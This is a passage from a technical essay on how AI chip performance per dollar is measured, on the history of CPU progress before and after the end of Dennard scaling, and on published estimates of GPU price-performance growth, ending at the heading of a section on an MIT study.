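# AI chip performance per dollar and the prospects for further improvement after Dennard scaling

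## What performance per dollar means and how it is calculated

The performance per dollar of an AI chip is its computing speed divided by its cost. Engineers measure speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is an addition or multiplication. FLOP alone is a count of operations. For decades, performance per dollar rose mainly because manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, the electrical switches that make up digital circuits. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Dennard scaling is the rule that shrinking transistors, with voltage lowered in proportion, makes them faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant. Dennard scaling ended around 2005, so today's AI chips have had to improve without it.

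People who forecast AI care about how fast performance per dollar improves because the computing behind a model equals the money spent on it times the operations each dollar buys. So far, computing has grown mostly through higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) credits much of the last decade's progress in machine learning to larger amounts of computing, and attributes only a modest part of that growth to better hardware. But spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, and once budgets level off, further growth will depend on how quickly computing gets cheaper. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $31 million in ten years if performance per dollar doubled every two years, and about $177 million if it doubled every four.

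### What an AI chip does

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Designers first built GPUs to draw images for games. "AI accelerator" is the wider term for any chip that speeds up AI work, and it also covers designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Nvidia dominates the field, with more than 90% of datacenter GPU sales according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

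Most of the work is matrix multiplication. A layer of a neural network holds a grid of learned numbers, and the chip multiplies that grid by a grid of inputs. According to Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes M × N × K multiply-adds, each of which is two operations. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows therefore takes about 1.1 trillion operations. An H100, the datacenter GPU that Nvidia announced in 2022, would finish them in about a thousandth of a second at its rated speed for 16-bit numbers.

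The H100 packs 80 billion transistors onto a die of 814 square millimeters, according to Nvidia (2022). A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. This one is close to the largest that current equipment can print, 858 square millimeters by Epoch AI's figure, and that ceiling is why recent AI chips join two or more dies. The H100's process node, meaning its generation of manufacturing technology, is 4N, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Newer nodes generally fit more transistors into the same area. (The number in a node's name was once a length in nanometers and is now closer to a brand.)

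### Peak speed and number formats

Peak speed can be calculated from a chip's specifications without running a program. Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* explains the steps using the A100, the H100's predecessor. The chip has 108 processing blocks, its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, and each block can finish 1,024 multiply-adds of 16-bit numbers per tick. Multiplying these three numbers, then doubling the result because a multiply-add is two operations, gives a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s.

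Nearly all of that comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction. Each first-generation core, introduced in 2017, multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third, which Del Sozzo and colleagues count as 64 multiply-adds per clock tick.

The number format is how many bits represent each number. FP32 uses 32, FP16 uses 16, and so on down to FP4. Fewer bits mean less precision, but also smaller circuits and less data to move, and halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Nvidia's H100 product page lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for FP16, but this figure assumes sparsity, meaning that at least two of every four consecutive numbers in a matrix are zero, so the chip can skip them. Only certain applications have zeros arranged that way. According to a footnote in the datasheet from Nvidia (2024), speeds are half as high without sparsity, so the H100 performs about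 989 trillion "dense" FP16 operations per second.

With a price of about $30,000 in 2023, the basic calculation is then

989 × 10¹² FLOP/s ÷ $30,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar,

or 33 billion operations per second for each dollar. Changing only the format, for the same chip at the same price, gives very different answers.

| H100 format | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | FLOP/s per dollar at $30,000 |
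|---|---|---|
| FP32, without tensor cores | 67 | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
| TF32 (a 19-bit Nvidia format), dense | 495 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| FP16, dense | 989 | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| FP8, with sparsity | 3,958 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |

The value in the bottom row is 59 times the value in the top row. A historical series that starts in FP32 and ends in FP8 includes much of that difference, and Del Sozzo and colleagues object to such series because precision can't be reduced indefinitely. But a series that uses only FP32 misses the gains from lower-precision formats. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, had the best FP32 performance per dollar, while Nvidia's RTX 4090 delivered about ten times as many operations per dollar in a 4-bit integer format, so a buyer who chose a card for AI by FP32 value would have picked the wrong one.

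### Achieved speed

Real workloads mostly run well below peak, and memory is one reason. An H100 keeps its data in 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which bytes move between memory and chip, is 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Peak speed divided by bandwidth is about 295 FP16 operations per byte, and a workload that does fewer leaves arithmetic circuits idle. In one of Nvidia's examples, a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs does 315 operations per byte when it handles 512 items at once, just enough to keep an H100 busy. The same layer does only about one operation per byte when it handles one item at a time, which limits the H100 to a third of one percent of its peak.

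A chip also runs slower when a job doesn't divide evenly among its processing blocks. An A100 has 108 blocks, so it can finish a job of 108 equal pieces in one pass. A job of 117 pieces needs a second pass that uses only nine blocks, and speed roughly halves. When a job runs on many chips, exchanging data between them also takes time.

The standard measure of efficiency is model FLOPs utilization, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines as the fraction of the hardware's peak speed that the model's own computation uses. For training, the usual estimate of that computation is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) processed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style overview, recommends aiming for more than 40% and lists 46% for Google's PaLM, a large language model trained on 6,144 TPUs. Epoch AI gave a range of 20% to 70% for training.

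Several 2026 reports give figures near the bottom of that range. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running on Nvidia's B300, and 18% when slow periods after restarts are included. The small Turkish legal models in *Mecellem Models* (2026) reached 19% to 21% on H100s. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) gives either 26% or 33% for a run on 256 of Nvidia's GB200s; the higher figure includes work repeated to save memory. So 40% describes a well-tuned run, and many runs get about half that.

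At 40%, an H100 that runs for four years (126 million seconds) performs

989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 1.26 × 10⁸ ≈ 5.0 × 10²² operations.

Dividing that total by $30,000 gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. At 20% utilization, the result is 8.3 × 10¹⁷. Assuming a two-year lifetime, the period over which Epoch AI spread prices in 2023, would also halve the result. Neither assumption affects the growth rate if it is the same for every chip.

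Most studies of long-run trends use peak speed anyway. The main reason, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, is that no benchmark covers every GPU from 2007 to 2025, while the theoretical maximum is available for all of them and is defined the same way for each. This choice is sensible, but it assumes that utilization holds steady from one generation to the next. If arithmetic speed improves faster than memory, peak speed will overstate the improvement that users see.

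Chips also differ in how much of their advertised speed they reach in practice. In *LLMQ* (2025), a single large matrix multiplication ran at three quarters of the advertised speed on Nvidia's L40S and at 108% on the much cheaper 5060 Ti. After five months of testing, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen concluded in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (2024) that the specifications of AMD's MI300X did not represent the performance a user could expect.

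### Four kinds of cost

The bottom half of the fraction is harder to pin down than the top. Published figures use four different costs.

The launch price is a chip's price at release. It is suitable for comparing chips over many years because each chip has only one. Epoch AI, whose dataset covers more than 180 accelerators, collects launch prices from sources such as news coverage and price archives. But large buyers negotiate in private, so the price they pay (the transaction price) may be quite different, and outsiders rarely see it.

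The H100's $30,000 price, for example, is a round number based on asking prices. Before the chip's release, Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* noted a Japanese listing above $30,000 for the slower PCIe version and guessed that the SXM version, rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s, would cost around $50,000. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from the GPU rental company Spheron, found single cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026. That price range alone changes the H100's result from 4.0 to 2.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

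Many users rent chips by the hour instead of buying them, often from "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Rental prices cover everything needed to keep the chip running, plus the owner's profit, and they change with demand. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A dollar of rent therefore bought 28% less computing on the same hardware.

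Advertised rental prices are also misleading. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different samples, so the gap between them doesn't precisely measure discounts. SemiAnalysis warns that posted prices often lag the market and that most capacity is rented under private contracts of six months or longer.

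The last basis, total cost of ownership, is the purchase price of the hardware spread over its life, plus power, data center and operating costs. It comes closest to what computing costs an owner, but it needs the most assumptions. SemiAnalysis' *MI300X vs H100* estimates this cost at $1.55 an hour for a neocloud's H100.

An H100 at 40% utilization performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FP16 operations an hour, which puts all of these on one scale.

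| Cost basis for one H100 | Dollars per hour | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 purchase price over four years | 0.86 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Total cost of ownership, SemiAnalysis model | 1.55 | 9.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| One-year rental contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | 2.74 | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Advertised rentals, October 2026 | 3.53 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ |

Someone who budgets from the first row and then rents at the last will get about a quarter of the computing they planned for.

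### Inflation

A dollar bought more in 2007 than in 2025, so a comparison across years depends on whether prices are adjusted for inflation. Del Sozzo and colleagues use nominal dollars, the prices at the time, without adjustment. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) converts all prices to 2024 dollars.

Adjusting for inflation makes progress look faster, because the later price is lower in earlier, more valuable dollars. If performance per nominal dollar grows 40% a year and inflation is 2.5%, growth in constant dollars is 1.40 × 1.025 − 1, or 43.5%. The difference is small in one year, but over the 18 years from 2007 to 2025 it would compound to a factor of about 1.56.

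Performance per dollar also depends on which price index is used to adjust for inflation. Our World in Data chose the US Consumer Price Index because no comprehensive index exists for AI goods and services. Its figures therefore measure computing relative to what else a household could have bought with the same money.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Some authors report growth per year and others report doubling time, the years a quantity takes to double at a constant rate. If g is the yearly growth rate as a fraction and T is the doubling time in years, then

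T = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) and g = 2^(1/T) − 1.

Doubling every two years is growth of 41% a year, and doubling every three years is 26%. Epoch AI also gives rates in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. A rate of 0.13 orders of magnitude per year is growth of 35% a year (10^0.13 − 1), or a doubling every 2.3 years.

Some studies track the price of a fixed amount of computing, which falls, and others track performance per dollar, which rises. The same improvement gives a different percentage in each, which can cause confusion when comparing studies. If the price per operation falls 30% in a year, computing that cost a dollar now costs 70 cents, so a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.43 times as much, a gain of 43%. In general, a fall of d in price gives a gain of d ÷ (1 − d) in performance per dollar, so a 50% fall is a 100% gain. Conversely, a 30% gain in performance per dollar is a 23% fall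 in price.

Confusing a 30% annual fall in price with a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar causes a large error over time. Over ten years, the fall in price makes computing about 35 times cheaper, whereas the rise improves performance per dollar only about 14-fold. Doubling times avoid this error because performance per dollar doubles in the time it takes the price to halve, which is 1.9 years if the price falls 30% a year.

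## How microprocessors fared before and after the end of Dennard scaling

Microprocessors, or CPUs, are the general-purpose chips that run PCs and servers. Their history is useful because it covers both the roughly two decades when smaller transistors made these chips faster and more efficient almost automatically, and the two decades after Dennard scaling ended, when that was no longer true. Most of the data concern speed, and price data are scarcer, so the history is better evidence about performance than about price.

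### Dennard's rule, step by step

Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when every part of a transistor shrinks in proportion. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) presented the rules for transistors about a thousandth of a millimeter in size. The main requirement is that the electric field inside the transistor stays constant. The field is voltage divided by distance, so if all distances shrink to 0.7 of their former size, the voltage must fall by the same factor. Engineers use 0.7 because its square is about one half, which makes each generation twice as dense as the last.

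- Area is length times width, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and twice as many transistors fit in the same space.
- Capacitance is the charge stored per volt. It is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator under the gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on and off. It falls to 0.49 ÷ 0.7 = 0.7.
- Delay is the time the current needs to move that charge. The charge is capacitance times voltage, or 0.49, and the current falls to 0.7, so delay is 0.49 ÷ 0.7 = 0.7. The clock can run 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast.
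- Energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.343, or about 0.35.
- Power per transistor is energy per switch times frequency: 0.343 × 1.43 = 0.49.
- Power per unit area is 0.49 ÷ 0.49 = 1, so it doesn't change.

A chip of the same size therefore had twice as many transistors, each 43% faster, so it could perform 2.9 times as many switching operations per second without using more power.

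All of this depends on the voltage falling with each generation. *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999), an analysis of Intel's processors, repeated the calculation with the voltage held fixed. Energy per switch then falls only to 0.7 of its previous value, and the faster clock cancels that saving, so each transistor uses as much power as before. Because each square millimeter holds about twice as many transistors, power density roughly doubles each generation and would be 35 times as high after five generations.

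| Change per generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage fixed | Voltage and frequency fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Clock frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Energy per switch | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Power per unit area | 1.00 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

Even with a frozen clock, a chip that uses all its transistors gets 43% hotter per unit area each generation.

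The industry never followed the rule exactly. *CPU DB* (2012), a Stanford database of 790 processors, shows that chips stayed at 5 volts until transistor features shrank to about 0.6 micrometers, because 5 volts was the common supply voltage. Between about 0.6 and 0.13 micrometers, voltage fell only with the square root of feature size. By the arithmetic above, this raises power density 43% per generation even if clocks speed up no faster than the transistors do.

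Clock speeds rose much faster than transistor speeds. Borkar found that frequency doubled each generation, partly because designers split the work into shorter steps, so less had to be done in each clock cycle. According to *CPU DB*, processors would have been running at only about 500 MHz if their clocks had just kept pace with the transistors. Power density rose more than 32-fold from Intel's 80386 in 1985 to the processors of 2005. So some of the progress that people attribute to Dennard scaling came from letting chips run hotter, which could continue only until cooling became the limit.

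### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor starts to conduct when the voltage on its gate passes a level called the threshold voltage. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, so designers can't lower the supply much without lowering the threshold too. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

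By Borkar's figures, leakage at 100 °C grows tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold voltage. He started with a threshold of 450 millivolts, falling 15% per generation. The first cut is about 68 millivolts, which multiplies leakage by 10^0.68, or nearly five. Since each generation of chips also had more transistors, he expected total leakage power to grow about fivefold per generation while the power that did useful work stayed constant. At that rate, leakage that began at 1% of useful power would overtake it after three generations.

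Dennard's rule also requires a thinner gate insulator each time transistors shrink, and by 2004 the insulator could not get much thinner. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), a summary of a New York Times report, describes transistors whose most critical layers were no more than five or six atoms thick, so current leaked even when they were switched off. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026), an explainer on a software engineering blog, states that leakage becomes serious at a thickness of about seven atoms. In 2007 manufacturers redesigned the gate with materials such as hafnium oxide, which let transistors keep shrinking.

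The new insulator didn't make voltages start falling again, as they had become hard to lower below about 1 volt. The same explainer fits two trends to the energy used by a single switch, an earlier decline of about 41% a year and a later one of about 20%. Energy efficiency was still improving, but the energy per switch now took about three years to halve instead of 16 months.

The explainer dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, while *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013) places it at the 90-nanometer node, which Intel introduced around 2004. Either date is reasonable because the decline was gradual.

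### Intel changes course

By the mid-1990s, chips had already passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate. Borkar warned in 1999 that if trends continued, a 100-watt processor would be followed by one that used about 2,000 watts in 2010. That assumed voltages would keep falling; if they didn't, he calculated that it would use 10,000 watts. He didn't expect anyone to build a 2,000-watt chip, so he argued that some other trend would have to change and suggested smaller dies.

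The end of Dennard scaling limited clock speeds. In May 2004 Intel acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall" by raising clock speeds and moving from 130 to 90 nanometers. "Classical scaling is dead," Bernard Meyerson of IBM told the New York Times, according to the Kurzweil Library's summary. Intel canceled Tejas, the planned successor to its Pentium 4 "Prescott", and a similar server chip called Jayhawk. InternetNews' *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips* reported that the company would instead move most or all of its processors to dual-core designs by 2005, putting two processor cores on one die.

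R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributed Intel's decision to cancel Tejas to power consumption and to trouble making high-frequency chips at 90 nanometers. But an Intel spokesperson quoted by IT World Canada denied that engineering or manufacturing difficulties were involved, and said that dual-core chips could arrive early enough to make more business sense. These explanations are compatible, since dual-core chips were the better product largely because of their power consumption.

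Two cores can do more work than one at about the same power because power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times frequency. If a designer lowers both voltage and frequency by 20%, a core's power falls to 0.8³, or about 51%, of its original value. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and can do 1.6 times the work. A single core with twice the transistors would perform only about 40% better than the original, according to Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that a core's performance grows with the square root of its transistor count. *The Future of Microprocessors* (2011) uses this rule throughout its review of Intel's chips.

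Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be divided. Under Amdahl's law, the part that must run in sequence limits the speedup, because it takes just as long however many cores share the rest. If that part is 10% of the running time, 16 cores make the program 6.4 times as fast, and an unlimited number would make it ten times as fast. Until 2004, old software sped up on every new chip. Afterward, programmers had to rewrite it to benefit, and some of it couldn't be rewritten.

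The change is easy to see in the results that manufacturers submit to SPEC, an organization that publishes standard sets of test programs. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (Wang, Furman and colleagues, 2024) averages the hardware specifications in these results for each edition of the tests.

| SPEC edition | Average clock, MHz | Average number of cores |
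|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 319 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 2,220 | 2.4 |
| 2006 | 2,519 | 8.3 |
| 2017 | 2,571 | 16.5 |

The average clock speed of submitted machines rose sevenfold between the first two editions and by 2% between the last two. Many of these machines are servers with large numbers of slower cores, so the fastest chips have higher clock speeds than the average.

*CPU DB* shows that transistors kept getting faster after clock speeds stalled. Designers had pushed the Pentium 4 to more than 30 short steps per instruction, which allowed a very fast clock but wasted energy. When power became the limit, they went back to fewer, longer steps. Over the next several years, faster transistors made up for the lost clock speed.

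### Growth rates by period

In slides from a talk, Hennessy (2020) shows how much progress slowed by plotting each year's highest single-core score on SPEC's integer programs. The series comes from the textbook he wrote with David Patterson. The growth rates below are for speed and are not adjusted for price.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 to 2003 | 52% | 1.7 |
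| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | 3.3 |
| 2011 to 2015 | 12% | 6.1 |
| From 2015 | 3% | 23 |

At the rates in the table, a core in 2018 was about nine times as fast as one from 2003. It would have been about 530 times as fast if speeds had grown by 52% a year.

The 52% growth rate was unusual. An earlier edition of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook puts growth at about 25% a year for the first 25 years of electronic computers, and roughly 35% after microprocessors arrived in the late 1970s. Compared with those earlier rates, the 23% growth after 2003 looks like a return to normal, and the real slowdown comes after 2011.

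Other analyses of SPEC data gave similar results for the first two periods. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) found growth of more than 50% a year until about 2004 and slower improvement afterward. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) found that speed rose 28-fold from 1996 to 2004, or 52% a year, and about fourfold from 2004 to 2011, or a little over 21% a year. The post was a check on much lower figures from industry. Bill Dally of Nvidia had put recent growth at about 5% a year, and a graph from AMD suggested that single-core speed was falling. The SPEC results don't support either claim for that period.

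However, they may also overstate how much the hardware improved. One of the 2006 programs, libquantum, spends most of its time in a single loop, and *CPU DB* reports that better compilers (the software that translates programs into machine instructions) raised its score 18-fold on unchanged hardware. Many results labeled "single-core" also relied on compilers that automatically spread the work over several cores. Software therefore accounts for some of the growth after 2006, and I'd treat 23% as an upper estimate of the hardware's contribution.

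The slowdown was so large because faster transistors had provided much of the earlier gains. *The Future of Microprocessors* divides a 1,000-fold improvement over 20 years into almost a factor of 100 from faster transistors and the rest from better design. *CPU DB* uses a different method and attributes about equal shares to each. By either estimate, designers lost one of their two main sources of improvement. Gains from better design also weakened, because many of the techniques that had made single cores faster, such as guessing which instructions a program will need next, used too much energy for the speed they added once power was scarce.

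None of these series measures cost, so treating their growth rates as growth in performance per dollar means assuming that chip prices stayed constant. Hennessy adds in his slides that the cost per transistor was also improving more slowly, and that transistors cost money even when unused. If so, growth in performance per dollar was slowing for two reasons: each new transistor added less speed, and its price was falling more slowly. Calculating how fast CPU performance per dollar grew would require prices matched to benchmark scores.

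### The dark silicon forecast

After clock speeds stalled, the industry planned to keep doubling the number of cores. In 2011 Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues forecast how well that plan would work, and they republished the forecast in 2013. They were concerned about "dark silicon", the part of a chip that must stay switched off because there isn't enough power to run everything at once.

If voltage and frequency stay fixed, the power used by a chip running all its transistors rises 43% per generation (last column of the first table). A chip with a fixed power limit can therefore run only 70% of its transistors at once after one generation, and 17% after five.

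Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced this rough calculation with three linked models.

The device model projects transistor speed and power over five generations, from 45 nanometers in 2008 to 8 nanometers, then expected in 2018. In its optimistic version, based on the industry's official roadmap, frequency rises 31% and power falls 35% per generation. In its conservative version, based on predictions by Shekhar Borkar, frequency rises 6% and power falls 23%.

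The core model uses 20 Intel and AMD processors made at 45 nanometers. It traces the best performance achieved for a given area and a given amount of power, from a small Atom core at about 2 watts to a fast Nehalem core at 31 watts.

The multicore model combines cores into whole chips and extends Amdahl's law to include caches and memory bandwidth. It covers both CPU-like chips with a few strong cores and GPU-like chips with many weak ones. For each of 12 parallel test programs, the researchers searched about 800 configurations for the fastest.

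The models limited every chip to 111 square millimeters of core area and 125 watts of power, the budget of a four-core Nehalem. Over the ten years, they projected a 7.9-fold improvement in performance under optimistic assumptions (23% a year) and a 3.7-fold improvement under conservative ones (14% a year), compared with 32-fold if performance doubled each generation. Even in the optimistic case, more than half the chip would have to be powered off at 8 nanometers.

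The researchers concluded that limited parallelism was the primary cause of the shortfall, with power a further limit in realistic settings. When they raised the power limit to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still sped up no more than tenfold, because they couldn't use more cores. When they instead made the programs 99% parallel and kept the limit at 125 watts, most sped up only about 15-fold. The best design under optimistic assumptions had 442 cores, but 35 cores delivered 90% of its speedup.

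Even the conservative version of the forecast was too optimistic about clock speed. It predicted that frequencies would rise 34% over the five generations, but they rose only 2% between the last two SPEC editions. The official roadmap implied a 3.85-fold rise, which would have taken a 3.2 GHz Nehalem past 12 GHz, far beyond what chips actually reached.

The forecast of core counts was about right for general-purpose machines. The 2017 SPEC results average 16.5 cores, close to the 20 at which the conservative version of the forecast reached 90% of its speedup. That average is also twice the 2006 figure, so the multicore era didn't end, contrary to what the paper's title suggests.

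The forecast was too pessimistic about core design because it held each core's efficiency per clock tick at its 2008 level, while designers continued to improve it. By the growth rates in the Hennessy and Patterson series, a single core became about 3.2 times as fast between 2008 and 2018, nearly matching the 3.7-fold gain in the conservative forecast for an entire chip. The comparison is rough because the test programs differ and some of the speedup came from compilers. Still, a parallel program that could also use the extra cores probably sped up more than 3.7-fold, though it would have fallen well short of 32-fold.

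The forecast departs most from events in its fixed limits on chip size and power, because manufacturers increased both. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) found that the power of flagship GPUs rose from about 150 to 300 watts and that their largest dies kept growing. Nvidia's H100, with a die near the maximum printable size, uses up to 700 watts. Bigger dies cost more, and the owner pays for the extra power. Still, the forecast assumed a 125-watt chip, so it can't establish how a 700-watt chip will perform.

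Manufacturers didn't leave half of each chip blank either. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had said that they didn't think dark silicon was desirable and that smaller chips were more likely. Designers could also use the space for cache, the fast memory on the chip itself, which needs about a tenth as much power per unit area as logic does, according to *The Future of Microprocessors*. Or they could run all the cores more slowly, or add specialized circuits that work only some of the time. A 2011 phone chip might already include 10 to 20 of these circuits.

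### What ended and what continued

The end of Dennard scaling and the end of Moore's law are different events, though people often confuse them. Dennard scaling's automatic gains in speed and energy efficiency ended around 2005. Under Dennard's rule, energy per switch fell by about 65% per generation, but with voltage fixed it falls by 30%. Over five generations, efficiency improves 211-fold under Dennard's rule and 6-fold with voltage fixed.

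Transistor density continued to rise. Sun and colleagues collected data on 4,031 CPUs and GPUs released since 2000 and found that transistor counts were still growing exponentially in 2019, though partly because dies were getting bigger. But Hennessy's slides show Intel's chips about tenfold behind Moore's law. The results may differ because the charts include different companies and products. Sun and colleagues had little data on Intel after 2014 because Intel stopped publishing transistor counts.

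Sun and colleagues also claimed, more surprisingly, that Dennard scaling had broadly held for GPUs until the 7-nanometer node. Their evidence is that power density stayed between 1.2 and 1.8 watts per square millimeter at most nodes. I don't think this shows that Dennard scaling held, because designers have to keep chips within what their cooling can handle, so they keep power density roughly constant either way. Energy efficiency is a better test. Dennard's rule implies that it doubles about every 1.3 years with two-year generations, whereas Sun and colleagues found that the FP32 FLOP/s per watt of GPUs doubled every three to four years.

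GPU clocks started this period far below CPU clocks, at around 600 MHz, so they had room to triple to 1.8 GHz while CPU clocks stayed flat.

### Two lessons

People draw two different lessons from this episode, and both have a bearing on AI chips.

The optimistic interpretation is that progress continued in other kinds of hardware. When single cores stopped getting faster, designers turned to multiple cores and then to specialized chips. *The Future of Microprocessors* explains why they hadn't specialized earlier: there was little reason to write software for a special-purpose chip if the next ordinary CPU would soon catch up with it. Once CPUs slowed down, the effort became worthwhile. For some tasks, circuits built for a single purpose can be 50 to 500 times as energy-efficient as a general-purpose processor. Ray Kurzweil extends the argument further back, claiming that computing improved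 exponentially throughout the 20th century. The National Research Council's history calls his exact numbers debatable but accepts the overall trend.

Progress became slower and more expensive after Dennard scaling ended. For an ordinary program that runs on one core, performance growth fell from 52% a year to 3%, and nothing has made up for the loss. Gains that used to come with each new chip now require new software, larger dies and more power. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues worried that if extra transistors did too little useful work, it would no longer pay to develop the next process node.

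How much a chip gains from additional cores depends mostly on the workload. The dark silicon study found that only four of its 12 programs had enough parallelism to sustain exponential performance growth even in principle, but it predicted that programs more than 99% parallel would keep benefiting from additional cores. Matrix multiplication, unlike most software, is that parallel, and this is the main reason to expect AI chips to do better than CPUs did.

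But the optimistic lesson has a weakness even for such workloads, because shrinking transistors was a single method that worked for decades, and many of its replacements can't be repeated in the same way. A designer can move a task from a general-purpose core to a dedicated circuit only once. After that, further gains require improving the dedicated circuit itself, which is made of the same transistors.

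## Rates of improvement measured across many chips

GPU prices are plentiful enough to do what the CPU record doesn't allow, which is to measure growth in performance per dollar directly. Researchers list many chips with their release dates, speeds and prices, then fit a curve that assumes a constant growth rate:

performance per dollar = α × e^(βt),

where t is time in years. Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line with slope β, which ordinary linear regression can estimate. The yearly growth rate is then e^β − 1, so a slope of 0.342, for example, means growth of 40.8% a year.

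Most results fall between 26% and 49% a year. Much of that spread comes from choices about which chips, number formats and prices to include.

### Epoch AI's estimates from 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Epoch AI merged two lists, one from the Median Group and one from Sun and colleagues, into a dataset of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. The prices came from those lists, and Epoch AI mentioned no adjustment for inflation. Across the whole dataset, FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72.

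For the 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13). The older cards in this group were middling value for their time and the newer ones were among the best, so Epoch AI suspected that labs had started buying better-value cards. That would shorten the measured doubling time even if the hardware improved no faster.

Performance per dollar improved more slowly among the 57 "top" GPUs, the best in each month by that measure, doubling every 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52). Epoch AI's best overall estimate was about 2.5 years, and it considered a doubling time below two years or above three implausible.

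It also had FP16 speeds for 91 GPUs, which gave a doubling time of 2.30 years. The interval, 1.69 to 3.62 years, was too wide to distinguish the FP16 rate from the FP32 rate. A 2019 analysis by Bergal had put the FP16 doubling time at 1.8 years when counting fused multiply-adds, but it used only nine data points.

Epoch AI's 2023 study examined 47 accelerators common in machine learning from 2010 to 2023, of which 33 had usable prices. FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. Epoch AI adjusted release prices for inflation. For chips without a clear release price, such as Google's TPUs, it estimated one from Google Cloud's July 2023 rental rates, assuming that Google kept a 40% profit margin.

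Neither of these FP32 trends includes tensor cores. On chips that supported it, tensor-core FP16 was on average about eight times as fast as ordinary FP32. FP32 speed was doubling every 2.3 years, so this speedup was equal to about seven years of progress at that rate.

People quote the third estimate most often, and in two incompatible ways. It comes from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman 2024). Epoch AI includes a share of the server in the chip prices by dividing the cost of a DGX, Nvidia's eight-GPU machine, by eight. It then converts the prices to October 2022 dollars with a producer price index for the data industry.

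Del Sozzo and colleagues list Epoch AI's result as a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, for both FP16 and FP32. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that costs drop 30% a year, which is equivalent to a 43% rise in performance per dollar. The two figures can't both be right if they describe the same data.

A later fit to Epoch AI's hardware data supports the faster rate. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the price of dense FP16 speed fell 30% a year across datacenter GPUs. However, this result depends heavily on the earliest chips. The prices they quote fell from $92 per trillion FLOP/s for the V100 of 2017 to $16 for the B200 of 2024, or only 22% a year, equivalent to a 28% annual gain in performance per dollar. The fitted decline is steeper because their sample also includes the P100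 of 2016, which has no tensor cores and cost about $300 per trillion FLOP/s.

### The MIT study of datacenter GPUs

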